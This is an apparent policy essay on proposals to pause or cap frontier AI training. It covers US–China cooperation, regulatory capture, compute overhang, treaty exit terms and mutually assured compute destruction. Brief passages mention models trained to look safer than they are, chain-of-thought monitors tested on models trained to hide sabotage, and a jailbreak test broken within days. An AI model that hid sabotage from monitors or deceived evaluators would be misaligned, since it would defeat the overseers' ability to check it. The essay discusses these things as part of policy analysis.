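Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. At the signing of the accord, Trump said there would probably be no second place in the race for super intelligence. The White House has, however, agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Global Times called the proposal in Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.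 A newspaper article is weaker evidence than a formal statement, but it suggests how Chinese officials might interpret an American offer.

China would have some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants it to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips from it. Sanders and Casar also combine international agreements with export controls. The controls protect the lead that makes an American slowdown possible, but they make a slowdown look like part of a plan to stay ahead. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But both leaders were giving up weapons they already had, while an AI pause would freeze a race in which one side is ahead. China would presumably want something in return, perhaps access to chips under inspection.

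Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This objection would not apply to a pause that included China, so Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe, would still apply.

### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

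According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, makes a similar complaint in Freedom Bunker. He says that labs with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out, and that Amodei does not address how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

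Supporters reply that the rules would exempt small companies. Amodei's principles cover only frontier developers, and Lieu's bill has a revenue test of $500 million. These exemptions are a good answer to the complaint about the cost of paperwork. Amodei also opposes using compliance as a shield against lawsuits, which would be a surprising position for a company seeking to protect itself.

A pause cannot exempt small companies. Under a ban at 10^25 FLOP, the largest labs could keep selling models they had already trained with far more compute, while nobody else could train a model of the same size to compete with them. Stricter enforcement would make their position safer. The government could take back some of the profit through a levy on revenue, or require the labs to let rivals sell access to their models at regulated prices, but the labs would keep their advantage until the pause ended.

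That is a real drawback of a pause, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify one. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be right. The charge also fits some drafts much better than others. Anthropic helped write its own draft, which sets the hardest test for the government to meet. The Sanders and Casar bill is hard to see as favoring the leading labs, since it might outlaw their best products.

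Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger. A secretary who could shut down any large model within hours would have power over companies whose products millions of people use. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to a court, but only after the model is shut down. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would protect better against abuse. The power might still be useful if the approval procedure were fast and set a lower bar than imminent catastrophe.

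### Starting with transparency

Since a general halt has so little support in Washington, many proposals begin with smaller steps. Put together, they suggest a route like this:

1. Companies report incidents and risk assessments. The AI Futures Project would add how they divide their compute and whether they have trained models to look safer than they are.
2. Outside auditors get access. The government vets them in advance and settles what they may see, so that they can start at once in an emergency.
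3. Companies try out limits at a low level, such as a 5–20% floor for safety research, while auditors practise checking them.
4. Congress gives an agency the power to block training or order a halt.
5. The United States uses what it has learned to negotiate common limits with China and then with other countries.

Even the Institute for Progress, which has doubts about slowing AI, supports some of the same preparation, including disclosure of risks and work with China on verification. Opponents of a pause can accept such steps because they leave the decision about pausing for later. That makes the early steps easy to pass, but passing them commits nobody to the later ones. The accord could satisfy politicians who want to be seen to act and leave the United States on the first two steps for years. Congress could prevent this by setting dates in the law for the later steps to take effect unless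 it votes to stop them.

The AI Futures Project is confident that serious slowing should begin once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start now, while others think this would do little or no good. They all want to try moderate limits immediately, partly because AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

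If the government had to act before it was ready, the group would reverse the usual order, starting with its stopgap halt and later replacing it with limits that let some training resume. This would be harder between countries, because the United States and China would take longer to agree on auditors than one government would take to appoint them. Without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips until the other could check what the chips were being used for.

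## Deciding when the pause ends

Most proposals for a pause explain how to start one in far more detail than how to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed how earlier treaties end and noted that writers on AI agreements had paid the question little attention. Some people see the lack of agreement about an ending as an obstacle to any treaty, understandably, since a government will hesitate to stop training without knowing what would allow it to resume.

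It is easier to agree on how a pause should end before it begins, when few people know which terms would benefit them. Two years in, a company with a large stock of new chips will want to resume immediately, while a company that still sells the best permitted model will argue for waiting.

If a treaty doesn't say how the pause ends, the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, apply. Its members can end the treaty if they all consent, but a single member can usually withdraw only if the members meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. Any one government could therefore legally keep the pause going forever by refusing consent, and a government that badly wanted to leave would probably break the treaty.

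### A date, a condition or a decision

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. A fixed end date avoids disputes about evidence, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone has learned to make AI safe. Finke adds that developers who expected no renewal would use the pause to prepare to speed up, and that anyone with an interest in the outcome would know exactly when to lobby.

A pause that lasts until researchers achieve something specific can adjust to how hard alignment turns out to be. However, companies with billions of dollars at stake will aim to meet the condition as written, even if that defeats its purpose. Choosing the wrong condition is also easy. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, would end when officials finished drafting safety rules, whether or not alignment had improved.

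Leaving the decision to a named body allows for unforeseen events, but it gives a few people great power over an industry. A sensible agreement would combine these methods: it would set a date for a mandatory review, specify the conditions reviewers must apply, and name the people accountable for the result.

Finding neutral reviewers is hard when the members are rivals. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that a domestic regulator can approve a company's next model, much as an aviation authority approves a plane, without sharing the company's secrets with competitors. If Chinese and American reviewers had to judge each other's models, each government would assume the reviewers were passing its methods to the other side. The governments could share their methods openly, which would end the leader's advantage, or approve nothing, which would make the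 pause permanent. Carlsmith hopes AI-assisted checks might solve this problem but doesn't claim to have a solution.

### What the proposed conditions require

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would keep the restrictions until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest waiting until the alignment field has been solving problems for years and there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. They leave the details open, but the treaty's executive council would presumably judge whether these conditions are met, which would give the United States and China a veto each.

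The record of solved problems would be the easiest part to document. The council could list known alignment failures at the start and count each year how many had a remedy that independent laboratories had reproduced. But researchers would build this record on models small enough to be legal, and solving twenty problems in small models would be weak evidence about the far more capable systems that worry MIRI. In a better test, researchers would predict how a slightly larger model will behave, the council would then permit one training run, and outsiders would check the predictions. This would need an exception to the ban, which MIRI might consider too dangerous.

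The October 2025 statement sets two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but names nobody to judge whether either is met. Surveys are the obvious evidence for a consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Somebody would have to decide how far that figure must fall and whose opinions count. Researchers at AI companies know the models best but may profit from resuming, while researchers whose grants depend on the pause have an interest in prolonging it. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China soon. Their answers would probably conflict but would provide a baseline.

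A government can measure public support with a poll or a referendum, but support can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety. If AI helped cure a common cancer, many people might want to resume development even if alignment had not advanced. Public support is a reasonable condition for a decision that affects everyone, but it can't replace evidence about the models' safety.

Jakub Pachocki's plan for limits on perplexity, which OpenAI published, has a narrower condition. It would keep each limit until there is a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then set another limit, so each milestone would end only one stage of the arrangement. Business Standard reported that Sam Altman endorsed the proposal.

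This is the easiest of the conditions to test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes tests of whether some agents are harder to monitor than others, and whether a more capable monitor can get more information from the same record. A standard might require a new monitor to catch 99% of planted sabotage by models trained to hide it. Pachocki doesn't say who would judge, and if the developers did, companies waiting to train would be judging their own monitors. Outsiders should at least choose the sabotage. Even then, a good monitor would only make misbehaviour easier to catch, without making the model better aligned.

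Passing a test can also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Finke describes a test of a safeguard against misuse in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten questions, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the test was opened to anyone, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. If the end of a pause had depended on the closed test, the pause would have ended by mistake.

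### How safe is safe enough

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports slowing AI when safety requires it, but warns against demanding a formal proof or near-unanimity before resuming. During the wait, people die of diseases that AI might cure, and nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation. He puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year and the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay need only lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile.

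Suppose the risk of catastrophe from resuming is 10% today and would be 7% after one year, 5% after two, 4.5% after three and 4.45% after four. Someone using the 0.75% figure would resume after two years, because a third year would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. Someone using the 0.1% figure would wait one more year. Neither would wait for the risk to reach zero, which might never happen on these numbers.

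Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On those terms, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Carlsmith reads this argument as justifying a delay of a few years at most, and objects that ignoring future generations is a glaring moral omission. Including them justifies a longer delay.

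Carlsmith's calculation is a good reply to people who demand certainty, but an authority couldn't apply it directly. Risk assessors who can't distinguish 0.5% a month from 1% won't know whether a year of research has lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. They could more realistically ask whether the past year's research had changed how developers train and monitor models, and whether another year was likely to do the same.

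### What earlier treaties suggest

Finke examined eight agreements on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for counting its purpose as achieved and letting its limits lapse. Their provisions for ending the limits mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, had a 15-year term, a possible five-year extension, and a right to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened a country's supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The later New START treaty was extended for five years shortly before it would have expired, but Russia then suspended its participation.

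Finke borrows most from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members weren't sure what to restrict, so they committed to research first and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. AI advances too fast for that order, so Finke would impose the limits first and decide later on the conditions for lifting them.

Finke's paper assumes that NATO and China sign a compute limit like MIRI's, that some outsiders could still develop frontier AI, and that members can't switch off each other's chips. Finke grades possible ways to end the pause on accuracy (whether they track the real risk), verifiability (whether members can tell when the condition for ending it holds), sovereignty (how much freedom members keep), and precedent (whether earlier treaties offer one), giving the most weight to accuracy, followed by sovereignty.

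| Ending | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
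| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness includes both alignment research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition for ending the pause that rates high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to specify it. The high grade for verifying an absence of incidents seems too generous, since Finke concedes that it may be unclear whether the AI or its user caused the harm. Somebody who wanted the pause to continue could also stage an incident.

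Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, subject to the members' approval. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members couldn't agree by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct, so members could respond before an outsider overtook them. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

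This plan is practical because governments could start before agreeing on what safe AI means. But a government that wanted to resume could get its way by rejecting every proposal for five years. If the agreement continued by default instead, a government that wanted a permanent halt could use the same tactic. A compromise would be to raise the limit by a small, fixed amount each year until the members agreed, so that no government could get everything it wanted by refusing. Finke suggests instead that a chosen group of members could decide for the rest.

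Four months' notice is also short if the departing member already has the chips. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed perform 10^25 FLOP in under three days. The member could prepare its code and data during the notice period and finish a forbidden run within a week of leaving. The other members would probably spend those four months preparing runs of their own.

### Compute overhang

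A compute overhang is a stock of chips and methods that builds up while a pause stops developers from using them for large training runs. Developers normally use improvements as they arrive, so each model is somewhat more capable than the last. Astral Codex Ten describes an overhang as leading to one giant jump instead, when the pause ends and companies rush to catch up.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s when a two-year pause begins. In 100 days at 40% of full speed, they could do

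100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

If the company doubles its computing power every year, its largest possible training run after a two-year pause will be four times as large, about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, each operation will achieve nine times as much. The first big run after the pause would then be equivalent to a run with 36 times (4 × 9) as much compute as the company could have used at the start.

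| What happens during the two years | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows fourfold a year, methods threefold | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Computing power doubles each year, methods improve threefold | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Computing power stays level, methods improve 1.9-fold | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The first row uses OpenAI's recent growth and is probably too high, because a company that can't train large models has less reason to buy chips, though it would still want some to serve customers. During the pause, companies would also use part of the overhang to give existing models more computation for each answer.

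OpenAI may already have had a small overhang, if gw is right that a backlog of research caused its 2026 jump in pretraining.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose made the overhang a central objection to pausing. Chips had doubled in performance per dollar every 2.5 years, so she calculated that they would be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden jumps, because people would have no time to notice a problem and correct it. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarises a more recent argument against pausing, part of which is that today's small overhang is one of the things going well.

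### Raising the limit in steps

Supporters of a pause reply that no serious proposal lifts all limits at once. Finke envisages gradual increases, Pachocki wants successive limits, and the AI Futures Project would replace its stopgap halt with looser rules. Even the 2023 letter expected developers to follow shared safety protocols after the pause. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. He would keep restraints at every new level and require developers to show that each step was safe.

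Belrose anticipated this reply. She argued that the computing power available for legal training would still grow faster during a phase-out than it would have without a pause, and that politicians would probably lift the limit hastily anyway. The first problem depends heavily on how many chips companies have. Suppose the limit was 10^25 FLOP and the authority now doubles it every six months, which is about as fast as OpenAI's computing power has grown. The company above could do a run 140 times larger than the old limit. If its computing power keeps doubling every year while the limit quadruples, the limit takes about seven years to catch up.

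If the company's computing power had stayed level throughout, its largest possible run would be only 35 times the old limit, and the rising limit would catch up in about two and a half years. A cap on chip production therefore makes a gradual end much easier to sustain. MIRI's council could impose one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new chips.

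The authority also has to be willing to lower the limit again. If a model trained at one step was much more capable than its developers predicted, raising the limit on schedule would defeat the purpose of having steps.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China that holds back improvements in methods while allowing chip stocks to grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the project's figures to estimate the danger if the deal collapsed. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the cycle would run about 25 times faster than in 2030, so a process that would have taken a year would take about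 two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the cycle would run about 600 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

The AI Futures Project accepts that unused chips could cause a very fast takeoff, and proposes mutually assured compute destruction to prevent it. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and the chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same arrangement. If either country cheated, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the cheater's chips. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the threat of destruction applies to computing power added after the deal.

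Forethought doubts that a country could detect another's cheating and destroy its chips within days, and even that might be too late. Its more serious doubt is whether the country would choose to attack. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would also stop the victim from punishing the cheat, because both would lose their data centres. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot industry, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

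China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040, compared with 35% for the United States. After the destruction, only chips in storage would remain, of which China would have 8% and the United States 80%. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove China's hesitation, but a false alarm could then lead to an attack.

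Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Carlsmith thinks this looks dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if countries learn to defend themselves against sabotage.

Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting methods improve slowly, because governments could build more chips later if they changed their minds, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had. However, large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning they can't, and better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Still, for a pause of a few years, a cap on chips looks much safer than a growing stock that each side has to threaten to bomb.

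### Ending too early, or never

A pause can lapse before anyone has done the work it was meant for. One early sign would be that nobody has proposed conditions for ending it a year before the renewal date. Another would be companies signing contracts for chips and electricity that make sense only if large training runs resume soon. Belrose expected that the decision about ending the pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to safety research, and that pressure to resume would grow as countries outside the pause caught up.

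By Carlsmith's figures, that pressure might come within a few years. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with the paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, but if it isn't, Finke's five years would be difficult to complete.

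The opposite failure is a pause that continues after the reasons for it have gone. The reviewing body might raise its standard each time someone met it, or be unable to say what result would satisfy it. It might also never allow the test runs that could supply the evidence it asks for. Companies that profit from owning the last frontier models trained before the pause would have reason to encourage it to continue. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers unless governments renew them, as one protection, but they also make it easier for a pause to lapse while it is still needed.

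In the first few years, it makes sense to risk ending the pause too late, because governments can correct that mistake later, just as they can raise a threshold that is too low. That argument weakens as secret projects become easier to run. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may eventually have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

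Each year, the reviewing body could publish the date when it expects to raise the limit and the results it is waiting for. This would make it easier to spot a pause that is being extended without good reason or ended too early. The body should have to explain which results are missing if the date slips by a year every year, and why the date has moved earlier if none of the results have arrived.
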